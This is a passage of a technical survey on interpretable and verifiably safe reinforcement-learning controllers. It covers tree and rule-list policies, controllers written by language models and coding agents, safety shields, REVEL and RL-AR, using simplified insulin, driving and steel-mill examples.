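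To avoid trying every tree, SPOT uses *branch and bound*. It divides the possible trees into groups and calculates an upper limit on each group's score by choosing the best tree in the group separately for each state. A single tree used for all states cannot score higher, so if the limit is below the score of a tree already found, SPOT can discard the whole group.

Xiong and colleagues compared SPOT with OMDT, the earlier method from *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, which solves the whole problem in a single optimisation. Both had an hour to find trees of depth 3 for nine problems with 256 to 7,958 states. SPOT did better on five and worse on four. When SPOT started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it did better on five, equally well on one and worse on three. One of the gains was large, from 0.05 to 0.64, but Xiong and colleagues overstate the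 results when they say that this version consistently outperforms OMDT.

SPOT is guaranteed to converge to the best policy only if a tree of the permitted size can express it, so the guarantee does not cover cases where a small tree performs worse than the best policy. The experiments also limited each search to five minutes. More fundamentally, SPOT plans with known dynamics and does not learn from experience. For a patient or a turbine, engineers would first have to learn a model, and SPOT could then exploit the model's errors as thoroughly as any other search.

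### Rules based on example states

Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, use neither trees nor formulas. Their policy is a short list of example states, each with an action. The agent compares the current state with all the examples and averages their actions, giving more weight to the closest:

$$\text{action}(s)=\frac{\sum_i w_i(s)\,a_i}{1+\sum_i w_i(s)},\qquad w_i(s)=c_i\,e^{-\tau\lVert s-s_i\rVert^2}$$

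Here $s_i$ is an example state, $a_i$ is its action, $c_i$ is a learned weight and τ determines how quickly an example's influence falls with distance. The 1 in the denominator represents a default action of zero, which dominates when no example is close. A reader can therefore tell when the agent is in a state unlike any of the examples.

Gradient descent adjusts the actions and weights, but not the example states. Akrour and colleagues choose these from states the agent has visited. Every second round, a random search tries replacing some of them and rejects any replacement that would change the policy too much at once. When the researchers let gradient descent move the examples freely, the policies became much harder to interpret because the examples no longer corresponded clearly to anything the robot did.

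A reader can still misjudge the agent's action from the list of examples. Suppose an insulin agent has one example that calls for 3 units and another that calls for 1, and their weights in the current state are 0.8 and 0.2. The dose is (2.4 + 0.2)/2, or 1.3 units, because the default action of 0 units has as much weight as both examples together. A doctor who looked up the closest example would expect 3 units.

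On seven simulated tasks, the policies with the most examples (20 or 40) beat PPO on five and a similar neural method, TRPO, on two. The policies with the fewest examples (5 or 10) were much easier to inspect but did worse than both networks on every task. Ten examples were enough for a four-legged robot with 28 state variables to walk, and that policy had 378 parameters compared with the network's 6,544. A two-legged robot only learned to stand, even with 40 examples.

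### The critic is still a neural network

SYMPOL, CUSTARD and the mixture of experts keep a neural network, the critic, that estimates values during training. The algorithm that trains the control trees also relies on a separate estimate of Q. Only the part that chooses actions is readable. An engineer could see that an update lowered the glucose threshold for an extra dose from 180 to 150, but not why the critic's estimates favored the change. If those estimates are wrong, the tree can learn a rule that is easy to read but harmful.

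The critic is needed only during training, so the deployed controller is entirely readable. Marton and colleagues argue that the critic can therefore be as complex as necessary, and SYMPOL performed worse when they gave the critic the same structure as the policy. This fits Rusu and colleagues' idea that learning a policy takes more capacity than storing one. The direct methods seem to succeed with a small policy partly because a separate, large network estimates values during training.

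### Controllers with a structure engineers already use

Engineers can also start with a familiar type of controller and let reinforcement learning adjust its parameters. A common choice is *model predictive control*, which replans at every step, like the planner in Hein and colleagues' comparison, and can keep actions within set limits. Errors in its model badly hurt that planner's performance, but tuning the controller based on its return on the real system can compensate for some of these errors.

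The simplest case looks only one step ahead. Let x be how far a patient's glucose is above the target, u the dose, and k the drop in glucose that the model predicts for each unit. The controller chooses u to minimise

$$(x-ku)^2+ru^2$$

where r sets how strongly it avoids large doses. The solution is

$$u=\frac{k}{k^2+r}\,x$$

With k at 50 and r at 2,500, the dose is 1 unit when glucose is 100 above the target. With r at 0, it would be 2 units. Because the dose changes smoothly with r, a policy-gradient algorithm can tune r. Longer plans have no such simple formula, but their first action usually still changes smoothly with the parameters, except in states where a limit determines the action. For example, when glucose is below the target, the best permitted dose is zero, and a small change in r has no effect, just as a small change in a tree's threshold has none.

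The controller has few parameters, and engineers know what each one means. The insulin agent, by contrast, resets 27 parameters at every step, so a reader would also have to understand the policy that resets them. But parameters tuned for return can lose their original meaning. In the example, k = 20 with r = 1,600 gives the same doses as k = 50 with r = 2,500. Both pairs therefore earn the same return, which can't be used to tell which is right, and a doctor who read the learned k as the patient's sensitivity to insulin could be badly mistaken. Engineers can avoid this by estimating k from the patient's records and letting reinforcement learning change only r.

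## Growing or searching for the controller's structure during learning

Reinforcement learning can tune r only because an engineer has already written the formula that contains it. Finding the formula itself, the tests in a tree, or the lines of a program requires searching among separate structures, with no gradient to guide the search from one to another. Some methods start with an almost empty controller and add parts as the agent gains experience. Others generate complete controllers, try each one, and build new ones from the most successful.

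### Trees that grew with the agent

Growing trees this way is older than deep reinforcement learning. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) traces it back to the G algorithm of 1991, which added tests to a decision tree as new examples came in. The original U-trees, which followed in the 1990s, learned only from the agent's own experience, whereas the version by Liu and colleagues learns from a network that has already been trained.

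Such a tree begins as a single leaf, so the agent treats all states alike. As the agent acts, ordinary Q-learning updates the leaf's value for each action, and the algorithm checks whether some test would divide the leaf's experiences into two groups with clearly different values. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the test replaces the leaf, with two new leaves below it. The Pyeatt method, a later variant, keeps a history of the changes to each leaf's Q-values and splits the leaf when the history seems to mix two distributions.

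In 2001, Driessens, Ramon and Blockeel extended this approach to relational regression trees. These trees test objects and their relations, such as whether one block stands on another, so the same tree can apply to five blocks or ten. Each leaf keeps running totals for every candidate test, which lets the algorithm compare tests without storing old examples.

In any tree that is adjusted rather than refitted, the top tests are based on the earliest data. Two groups of Q-values in that data may differ only because the agent learned something between collecting them.

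A bad test at the top is also hard to correct. Suppose three tests would make a good controller, but the tree first splits on an irrelevant feature. The algorithm then has to find the three useful tests on each side of the split, with about half the data each time, and the finished tree has seven tests. To remove the top one, the algorithm would have to merge two subtrees that may have developed differently, or discard one and lose what it learned there.

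### Splitting only when the policy would improve

Roth and colleagues criticise the older methods for splitting a leaf whenever this makes the Q-values more accurate, even if the agent would go on choosing the same actions. Their algorithm estimates how much a split would raise the return:

$$\text{gain} = V\Bigl[v_L\bigl(\max_b Q_L(b) - Q(a)\bigr) + v_R\bigl(\max_b Q_R(b) - Q(a)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here V is the share of time the agent spends in the leaf, and $v_L$ and $v_R$ are the shares of that time spent on each side of the proposed test. $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ are the estimated action-values on each side, and Q(a) is the whole leaf's value for the action the agent just took.

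Suppose a robot spends a fifth of its time in one leaf, with half of that time near the goal and half far away. Near the goal, driving forward is worth 90 and reversing 70. Far away, they are worth 40 and 20. The average value of driving forward in the leaf is therefore 65. A method that splits leaves to make their values more accurate would split this one, but the robot should drive forward in both cases, so the gain from splitting is 0.2 × (0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 25) = 0.

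Now suppose the leaf covers states with an obstacle on the left or on the right. Turning right is worth 60 when the obstacle is on the left and 20 when it is on the right, while turning left is worth 20 and 50, respectively. Without a split, the robot always turns right, for an average of 40. The gain from splitting is 0.2 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10) = 3.

The formula can give a misleading gain while the agent is exploring, because the action just taken may be a bad one. If the robot near or far from the goal has just reversed at random, Q(a) is 45 instead of 65. The gain is then 4, although a split would still not change the policy.

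A split happens only if its gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls by 0.01% with every step and returns to its starting value after each split. With a starting value of 10 million, it takes about 161,000 steps to fall to 1. By then the agent has almost stopped exploring, so even the first split is based on reasonably good estimates.

Roth and colleagues tested the algorithm on a single task, in which a robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. After 500,000 steps, the Pyeatt method's trees had 194 nodes on average and a return of −75.7. Conservative growth produced trees with 20 nodes and a return of −18.6. When they forced the Pyeatt method to produce trees of about 20 nodes, its return fell to −102.6.

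With the starting threshold of 10 million, all ten trees had seven nodes, three of them tests. Nine did about as well as the larger trees, and one failed. Only three waits of 161,000 steps fit into 500,000 steps, so the schedule may have determined the size of these trees as much as the task did. The algorithm never removes a test, so a person following the training would see one new test at a time, always at the bottom of the tree.

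### Evolving whole rule lists

*BASIL* evolves a population of 200 controllers. Each is an ordered list of rules, and each rule has one or more conditions and an action. The controller goes down the list, takes the action of the first rule whose conditions all hold, and uses a default action if no rule applies. One generation works like this:

1. Run each list for five episodes and average its returns.
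2. Subtract a penalty λ for every condition in the list, so that a shorter list wins if two perform equally well.
3. Compare the list with others like it in an archive. The archive is a grid in which each cell keeps the fittest list with a certain number of rules and a certain average threshold.
4. Build the next population from the best quarter. Join the beginning of one list to the end of another, or change a condition, an action or a whole rule.

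The archive keeps the search from settling on one kind of solution too early. A one-rule list competes only with other one-rule lists, so it can stay in the archive and improve even while longer lists earn more reward. At the end, engineers can choose from controllers of different sizes. However, the average threshold is a crude measure of variety because it mixes quantities such as angles and velocities.

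| Task | Rule list | Deep Q-network | Size of the rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 1 rule, 2 conditions |
| Mountain car | −88.7 | −108.2 | 5 rules, 7 conditions |
| Acrobot | −75.1 | −94.2 | 3 rules, 7 conditions |

In practice, the mountain-car list pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, like Hein and colleagues' simplest formula. It pushes right whenever the car is moving right. A later rule pushes left whenever the position is below 0.6, which is always true because the episode ends at 0.5, so the rule after it never applies. One of the Acrobot rules contains the same condition twice. The penalty on conditions had not removed these redundancies when the search stopped, but a reader can remove them by hand.

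The cart-pole search in *BASIL* used 5,000 episodes (five generations of 200 lists, with five episodes per list), while the deep Q-network needed 360. *BASIL* nonetheless describes the search as sample-efficient because it took five generations and less than four seconds. The search was faster because checking two conditions takes almost no computation.

### Evolving rules together with a network

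Rule lists need inputs that people understand, such as an angle. If the input is an image, a network has to convert it into such inputs first. Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael (2026), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies*, learned the rules and the network at the same time. Their task was classification, not control, and they use "policy" to mean a set of rules.

Each example consists of eight images of handwritten digits, each showing whether a fact is true (1) or false (2). A hidden set of rules determines the example's label from these eight facts. The system starts with no rules and an untrained network. In every generation, it produces variants that add a random rule, shorten the latest rule or leave the rules unchanged. Each variant either inherits its parent's network or starts with a new one. The rules help train the network by determining which combinations of facts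 could explain each label.

Across 150 runs, median accuracy reached about 99%. Some runs got stuck for many generations when a new rule required several facts to be all true or all false. In those runs, the network learned to classify every image as the same digit, so the rule always applied and gave the more common label. An engineer who read only the rules would not have noticed that the network was misclassifying images.

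An ordinary network with no rules reached a median above 98% after 100 passes through the data. In Thoma and colleagues' set-up, a single generation trains at least 22 networks for five passes each, or at least 110 passes in total, and a run could last 500 generations. For a controller, every variant would also have to act in the environment.

### Controllers written by language models

Evolutionary methods usually change programs at random, and most random changes to ordinary code produce code that does not run. Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, had a language model write the changes instead. They prompt the model with two of the best programs so far and request a better one. A simulator runs and scores each new program, and good programs go into a database for use in later prompts. The language model does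 not change, and the finished controller runs without it.

One of Bosio and Mueller's tasks was to swing up a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The best program pushes as hard as it can in the direction of the swing until the pendulum is within 0.5 radians of upright, then switches to a linear formula. Even readable code can be restated incorrectly. The program reverses the sign of the angle before using it, but Bosio and Mueller omit this step when they restate the controller as an equation. Taken literally, their equation would push the pendulum away from the top.

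In another task, a moving cup has to catch a ball on a string. Bosio and Mueller noticed that the ball often hit the side of the cup, so they added a condition that lowers the cup slightly when the ball is higher up. They could not have made this correction by editing a network's weights. Over 10,000 test episodes, the cup then missed the ball much less often.

Each search generated about 10,000 programs and took about ten hours on one graphics processor. Bosio and Mueller attribute this to the lack of gradients, and suggest having the language model write only the program's structure and letting an optimiser set the numerical parameters. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) do this in *Code to Control*, using a gradient-free numerical search. They report results competitive with deep reinforcement learning on Atari games, Flappy Bird and simulated robots, with fewer environment steps.

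The feedback given to the language model also matters. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three search methods on Lunar Lander, allowing each about 45 calls to the model. Two methods that mainly showed the model earlier programs and their scores averaged 9 and 6 points. A third also described how the landings had failed and gave hints about the task, and averaged 67. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) adds visual feedback on the controller's behaviour, and its programs performed about as well as PPO on two benchmarks.

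With 200 calls, Guo and colleagues' best method produced a 59-line program that scored 144 points and landed successfully in 70% of episodes. PPO scored 214 but landed successfully in only 60%. Guo and colleagues emphasise the landings, but they used ten episodes per evaluation during the search, and a difference of one landing in ten episodes is enough to produce a gap of ten percentage points.

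### The strongest results of 2026

More capable language models can work as coding agents, which run experiments, read the logs and decide what to change next. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) tests such agents on 13 simulated fluid-control problems. The agents had the same number of simulation steps as deep reinforcement learning, and failed attempts counted towards the limit. They could not look inside the simulator or use neural networks.

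The best controllers written as code beat the best neural networks on eight problems, matched them on two and did worse on three. In a turbulent channel, they reduced drag by nearly 40%, compared with about 30% for the best network. The average cost was about $12 per problem. This is the fairest comparison so far between searching for code and training a network.

One of the controllers acts on waves in a thin falling film of liquid. It summarises the shape of each approaching wave, waits 11 steps for the wave to arrive and then responds. To adapt it from five jets to ten, the agent kept this structure and changed only a few numbers. On another problem, flow around a cylinder, controllers with access to the whole flow did worse than one that used only the standard sensors.

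In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) ran a coding agent 342 times across 57 Atari games. After a million steps, the agent's median score with image input was 0.32, where 1 is a human's score, clearly higher than PPO's. At about ten million steps, PPO scored higher, with 0.88 to 0.92 against the agent's 0.81. Part of the agent's early lead may come from information about these games in the language model's training data.

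In Breakout, the coding agent's program reached the maximum score of 864. An early version returned every ball but got stuck at 387 points because the ball kept following the same path. The agent noticed this in a recording and added a rule that varies the return after a long time without points. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires long sequences of moves, the best program scored 400 by replaying 86 fixed manoeuvres.

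Some of these programs are only partly readable. A program for a simulated four-legged robot scored about 3,160 with a rhythmic gait, and about 6,000 when it also tested dozens of short action sequences in a copy of the simulator at every step. A reader can tell from the code how the program searches, but not which action the search will choose. Weng also warns that a program becomes unmanageable if the agent only adds patches, and instructed the agent to simplify the code after each new best score.

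*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) tested coding agents against human-written programs in 12 games from a university programming competition. The strongest agent, Opus 5.5 with Claude Code, took first place in six games. No agent came first in the other six, which mostly had longer rules.

In one strategy game, another agent's program rose from 41st to 2nd place, with the largest gain coming from concentrating upgrades on two units. Two other ideas dropped it to 46th and 43rd, and each time the agent went back to its best version. Yang and colleagues count only the best version, as most search methods do, but the bad versions would also have counted if each one had controlled a real machine.

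### Every candidate has to be tried

All these methods learn how good a structure is by letting it act. The table gives the experience behind some of the results:

| Search | Task | Experience used | Return of the best controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | Robot navigation | 500,000 steps | −18.6 |
| *BASIL* | Cart-pole | About 5,000 episodes | 500 |
| *BASIL* | Mountain car | About 7,000 episodes | −88.7 |
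| Guo and colleagues | Lunar Lander | About 1 million steps | 144 |

Roth and colleagues' tree learns from every step because each reward updates a leaf. An evolutionary search reduces a whole episode to one number, which does not show which rule caused a failure. A language model can often identify that rule from the logs, which may explain why it needs fewer candidates.

An evolutionary search as short as the cart-pole one, with one simulated day per episode, would take 5,000 patient-days of insulin dosing, or almost 14 years. Fox and colleagues' neural agents trained on about 16 years of experience, so evolution does not necessarily need more. But its first 200 controllers would be random rules, and one might give the largest dose whenever glucose is above 60. Later generations would still include harmful variants, because changing a single threshold can make a good rule dangerous. Hein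 and colleagues avoid this danger by testing their formulas in a learned model, but then the search can favor formulas that work only because of the model's errors.

Guo and colleagues suggest that language-model search is especially useful where real trials are expensive or dangerous, but their own experiment does not support this, since the search used about as many steps as PPO. Language models also produce some very bad candidates. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) searched for controllers for a simulated steel-rolling mill, where each slab passes between rollers several times until it is thin enough. Although the language model received the simulator's source code and advice on metallurgy, three of the four controllers scored between −80 and −89 when the search required completely different strategies in one run.

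In 52 runs with 730 rounds of writing and testing, the best controller scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written one. Only one run found it, and a typical run's best controller scored about 30. Half the runs found their best controller within four rounds, so Siboni and colleagues recommend restarting after 10 to 20 rounds instead of continuing one long search.

Engineers can check a controller written as code before it acts. Siboni and colleagues built an automatic check that takes about 0.05 seconds per controller and could reject unsafe ones during the search. A theorem prover confirmed that none of the 174 controllers they examined would ever roll the steel too thin or exceed the permitted reduction per pass. But the best controller still exceeded the force or torque limits 13 times in 81 simulated jobs, because the proofs covered its commands but not the resulting forces.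 It also got stuck on 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. In one, the remaining thickness was 0.000015 millimetres too large for the final pass, so the controller kept commanding a reduction too small for the mill to carry out.

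## Keeping the system safe while the controller is still being learned

A readable controller can still be unsafe. Engineers could read every line of the best steel-mill program, but it still exceeded the force or torque limits. "Give five units whenever glucose is above 100" is also a clear rule, and it would soon endanger a patient. A controller can also be safe but hard to read. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) repaired five learned cruise controllers and proved that they would never hit a car ahead that drives at constant speed. These controllers are circuits made of small lookup tables, which are easy for a verification program to check but hard for a person to interpret.

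A readable model gives people a chance to notice a fault before it does harm, and it can be much easier to verify than a network, as VIPER's trees are. But a proof about a surrogate does not cover the network it copies. An insulin agent that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If a tree matches 99% of them, the agent departs from the tree about three times a day, and a proof that the tree never gives a dangerous dose does not apply to those three decisions. The proof protects the patient only if the tree sets the dose itself or can override the agent.

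*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety. At the lowest, training encourages the agent to respect a limit, for example through a penalty like the one Fox and colleagues added for ending an episode early. At the middle level, the system respects the limit with at least a stated probability, and at the highest it always does. Brunke and colleagues stress that guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure that engineers put into the problem. An agent without this prior knowledge has to cause some failures before it can learn to avoid them.

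### How a shield decides what to block

A *shield* checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces those it cannot show to be safe. It can work during training, afterward, or both. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a common type that engineers compute before the agent takes its first action. To do this, the engineers need a precise statement of what must not happen and a world model that gives the probability of every transition. The model can omit anything irrelevant to safety.

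A program then calculates the risk of each action:

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

Here h is the number of steps to look ahead, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and risk(s′, h−1) is the chance of a violation from s′ if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold ε.

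Suppose ε is 0.05 and a car is approaching an icy bend. If the car keeps its speed, it has a 10% chance of reaching a state where even the safest driving fails 60% of the time. The risk of keeping speed is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which exceeds ε, so the shield blocks it. If braking lowers the chance of reaching that state to 1%, the risk of braking is 0.006, and the shield permits it.

The threshold applies to one decision at a time. The calculation assumes that the agent drives as safely as possible after the action, but the agent can take another permitted risk at the next step. Ten decisions that each add a 5% risk give a total risk of about 40%. Only a threshold of zero prevents risk from accumulating this way, and even that guarantee depends on the model's accuracy.

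In some states, every action exceeds the threshold even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Rieder and colleagues' shield then permits only the least risky action, while other designs switch to a fixed response such as braking or landing.

### Explaining the shield instead of the agent

The finished shield is a table that lists the permitted actions for every state. For a simulated three-lane motorway where the car can change its speed, the table has 232,216 entries, too many to help a driver understand why the shield blocked a lane change. A single decision tree for the same shield has 555 nodes. Such trees grow large partly because each leaf must list all the permitted actions, so small differences between these sets of actions require extra tests.

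Rieder and colleagues therefore split the explanation into three levels. Suppose a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7, and an operator asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed:

- A tree for the whole state space sorts states into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. The state is critical, because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, so only some actions are permitted.
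- A second tree covers only the states in that leaf. Below 5 metres, it permits only braking.
- A diagram of possible futures shows what would happen otherwise. The vehicle would move to position 5, and from there even braking would end in a collision within two steps.

The table gives each shield's size and the number of nodes in the trees. The second-level figures are averages because each critical or dangerous leaf has its own tree.

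| Task | Entries in the shield | Single tree | First-level tree | Second-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

Splitting the explanation helps most with the variable-speed tasks and hardly at all where a single tree was already small. In the largest task, the second-level trees together may well have more nodes than the single tree, but an operator needs only one of them at a time. The trees depend on tests that people supply, such as tests of the distance to the nearest vehicle. Rieder and colleagues measured only the trees' size and have not yet studied whether people understand them.

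These trees avoid two weaknesses of a surrogate for the policy. They reproduce the shield exactly, so fidelity is not an issue, and they stay valid while the agent learns because the shield does not change with the policy. An engineer can study them once, before training starts, and know what the agent will never be allowed to do. But they do not show which of the permitted actions the agent will choose, or why.

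### REVEL

The shield described above needs a finite list of states and actions. Insulin doses and steering angles vary continuously, so a shield for them has to work with ranges. A shield designed before training also has to be cautious everywhere, which can keep the agent from behaviour that is both good and safe. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) addresses both problems with REVEL, which updates its shield during training. The shield is a readable controller that takes over whenever the neural network proposes an action that might be unsafe.

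REVEL needs three things before training starts: a definition of the unsafe states, a simple controller that engineers have written and proved safe, and bounds on the dynamics. For every state s and action a, the bounds give a set $P^{\#}(s,a)$ that contains every state that could come next. The bounds don't have to include the probability of each state.

The proof of safety rests on an *invariant*, a set of states φ that meets three conditions. It contains every starting state, it contains no unsafe state, and the simple controller can never leave it, even in the worst case the bounds allow. With f for the network and g for the simple controller, the combined controller is

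$$h(s)=\begin{cases}f(s) & \text{if } P^{\#}(s,f(s))\subseteq\varphi\\ g(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The network acts if every possible result of its action is in the invariant. Otherwise, the simple controller acts. Either way, the next state is in the invariant, so the simple controller can always take over.

In a much simplified model of a patient, glucose rises by 0 to 20 between decisions, and each unit of insulin lowers it at once by 30 to 50. The simple controller gives one unit when glucose is 200 or above and nothing below that. The range from 80 to 250 is then an invariant, meaning that glucose that starts in the range stays in it. Glucose below 200 stays the same or rises to at most 220, and one unit brings glucose of 200 to 250 down to between 150 and 240.

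Suppose glucose is 150 and the network proposes one unit. The next reading will be between 100 and 140, so the dose goes ahead. If the network proposes two units, the next reading could be between 50 and 110. Part of that range is outside the invariant, so the simple controller takes over and gives no insulin.

Checking only that the next state is safe would not be enough. Kresse and colleagues point out that a car going too fast may be safe for the moment but unable to avoid a later crash. The invariant excludes such states.

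### One round of training in REVEL

REVEL trains in the same rounds as PROPEL, with two changes. The network starts each round as an imitation of the simple controller instead of a correction to it, and the projection allows only controllers that a program can prove safe. REVEL then computes the new controller's invariant for the next round. While the network trains, the combined controller acts, and the simple controller and its invariant stay fixed.

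The proof concerns only g and φ and holds whatever the network outputs, so the network can change thousands of times between two proofs without ever being verified itself. Avoiding that verification is essential because the best tools that Anderson and colleagues tried in 2020 could not verify any of their networks within half an hour.

The simple controller divides the states into regions with linear tests and uses a linear formula in each region. To refine it, REVEL splits a region in two and fits a new formula on each side. It keeps the change if the result is closer to the combined controller. Before each small adjustment to a formula, REVEL looks for a range of parameter values around the current ones in which every controller is safe. If the adjustment would take the parameters outside this range, REVEL moves them back to its edge.

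The verification program works with ranges of states instead of single states. These ranges contain every state the system can reach and usually some it cannot. The program may therefore reject a safe controller, but it never accepts an unsafe one as long as the bounds on the dynamics are correct.

Updating the simple controller can give the network more freedom. Suppose the first version stops a car by braking at 4 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second it needs 50 metres to stop, so the invariant excludes any state where the car is going that fast with less than 50 metres in which to stop. If a later version brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs only 25 metres, and the network is allowed to drive in many states that were previously excluded.

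Frequent intervention also slows learning. When the simple controller acts, the result does not depend on what the network proposed, so the policy gradient contains no information about that proposal. Anderson and colleagues' bound on the average shortfall adds a term to PROPEL's bound that is proportional to ζ, the largest probability that the simple controller has to step in.

### What REVEL prevented, and at what price

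Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated control problems, with five runs each. They compared it with two neural methods: DDPG with a penalty for violations in its reward, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep the expected number of violations below a limit. The table shows seven of the ten problems. The violations are averages per training run, and the last two columns show how REVEL spent its computing time.

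| Task | Violations, DDPG | Violations, CPO | REVEL: minutes on the network | REVEL: minutes on the simple controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 32 | 89 |
| Obeying a speed limit, with noise | 1,130 | 8,526 | 16 | 213 |
| The same in two dimensions | 107 | 0 | 16 | 425 |
| Avoiding an obstacle on the way to a goal | 96 | 119 | 73 | 361 |
| Driving around an obstacle and back | 4,956 | 22 | 73 | 265 |
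| Swinging up a pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 22 | 2 |
| Following another car | 4 | 673 | 18 | 1 |

Each neural method violated the limits on eight of the ten problems. REVEL's proof rules out violations for a fixed number of steps from any state in the invariant. This guarantee is weaker than a proof that covers all time, but it applied to every controller that acted during training, including the first.

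Keeping the system safe did not usually reduce performance much. REVEL did about as well as DDPG or better on seven of the ten problems. On four problems, it beat a version that kept the original simple controller throughout, by a wide margin on mountain car and the noisy speed-limit task. When following another car, the version with the fixed controller slowed down early. REVEL closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing, while the DDPG and CPO controllers hit the car in front.

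All these results depend on bounds that the researchers wrote by hand. They knew the equations of each simulator and enclosed every curve, such as a sine, between straight lines. Nobody has such equations for a real patient. If one unit could lower the simplified patient's glucose by 90 instead of 50, one unit at 150 would still pass the check, and glucose could fall to 60. Anderson and colleagues warn that people may trust the guarantee even if they have described the system or the safety limit incorrectly. Wider bounds would make such mistakes less likely, but they would make the invariant smaller or leave no controller that the program can prove safe.

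REVEL is also only partly readable, because the final controller combines the network with the simple controller. An engineer can read the simple controller and see when it takes over. But the system uses the network's actions whenever they pass the check, and the reasons for those actions remain hidden.

### The cost of verifying again and again

On eight of the ten problems, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its time updating and verifying the simple controller, although it did this only five times per run. In the two-dimensional speed-limit task, five updates took about seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for training the network. The pendulum and the car-following task took a minute or two because their safety limits were simple.

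Proving a controller safe again after every policy update would require much faster verification. Kresse and colleagues' results suggest that this is now possible for small systems. Their controllers divide the range of each input into intervals, which splits the state space into boxes with one action each. A verification program can follow sets of boxes step by step without working out what a network would do across a continuous range. For the cruise controllers, verification and repair together took about 2 seconds when the program was given the states that made a crash unavoidable, and 19 seconds when it was given only the definition of a crash and tried full braking as the remedy.

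Neural networks have become easier to verify too. In the same comparison, an ordinary network needed about half an hour on average for a cycle of verification and retraining that ended with a proof. But the problem has only two state variables, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the most important challenge. They also repaired controllers that had finished training, so nobody has shown yet that their method is fast enough for a controller that is still learning.

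Another of their experiments shows why test runs cannot replace a proof. A controller for a simulated car caused no accident in 1,000 test runs, but the verification program could not rule out an accident after three steps. The danger may have been real but too rare to appear in the tests, or it may have come from the program's cautious estimates. The repair, which produced a controller with a proof of safety, took 42 seconds and changed the action in 39 boxes, some of which the car had almost never entered.

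### RL-AR

Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, consider repeated verification too expensive. Their method, RL-AR, does without proofs. It runs a model predictive controller and a neural agent side by side and blends their actions:

$$a(s)=\beta(s)\,a_{\text{MPC}}(s)+(1-\beta(s))\,a_{\text{RL}}(s)$$

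The predictive controller never changes. It plans with an estimated model of the system and keeps its plans within the safety limits. The weight on its action, β(s), comes from another neural network and starts close to 1 in every state. If the predictive controller outputs a dose of 1 unit of insulin, the untrained agent outputs 5 units and β is 0.95, the patient receives 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2 units.

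Training adjusts β to raise the estimated return. Frequently visited states supply most of the examples, so β falls there first, as the agent becomes better than the predictive controller. In rarely visited states β tends to stay near 1, but this is not guaranteed because RL-AR does not count visits. An update based on common states can also change a network's output for rare ones, as Schaul and colleagues found with policies.

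Tian and colleagues counted how many of the first 100 training episodes ended in failure, averaged over five runs. Two of their tasks simulate glucose control, one with insulin alone and one with insulin and glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

| Method | Insulin | Insulin and glucagon | Chemical reactor | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictive controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
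| Predictive controller plus a learned correction | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| CPO | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100 | 21.8 |
| Agent with a learned safety editor | 6.8 | 74.6 | 97.2 | 17.4 |
| Neural agent (SAC) | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

The method in the third row also started from the safe predictive controller, but nothing limited the correction the agent added, and it failed on every task. A safe starting point is therefore not enough unless something keeps the agent close to it.

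After training, RL-AR earned about the same return as the unrestricted neural agent on cart-pole and a higher return on the other three tasks. Each step, including learning, took 0.037 seconds on average.

The record of no failures is weaker evidence than a proof of safety. Five runs of 100 episodes without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6% per episode, which would be far too high for a patient. Blending can also create danger, because the average of two safe actions may be unsafe, as in the earlier example of steering around an obstacle. Once β has fallen to zero in a state, the neural agent acts there alone and nothing checks its action.

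RL-AR's safety also depends on the estimated model. Tian and colleagues varied two parameters of the simulated patient and found that RL-AR failed only when both were at most three-eighths of the values in the model. That margin is generous, but they tested only two parameters in a simple simulation. In every failure, the predictive controller harmed the simulated patient because its model was misleading, and the agent learned to correct the controller only afterwards.

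During training, an engineer can use one number, β, to see how far the system has moved from a familiar controller in any given state, but the agent itself remains a neural network.

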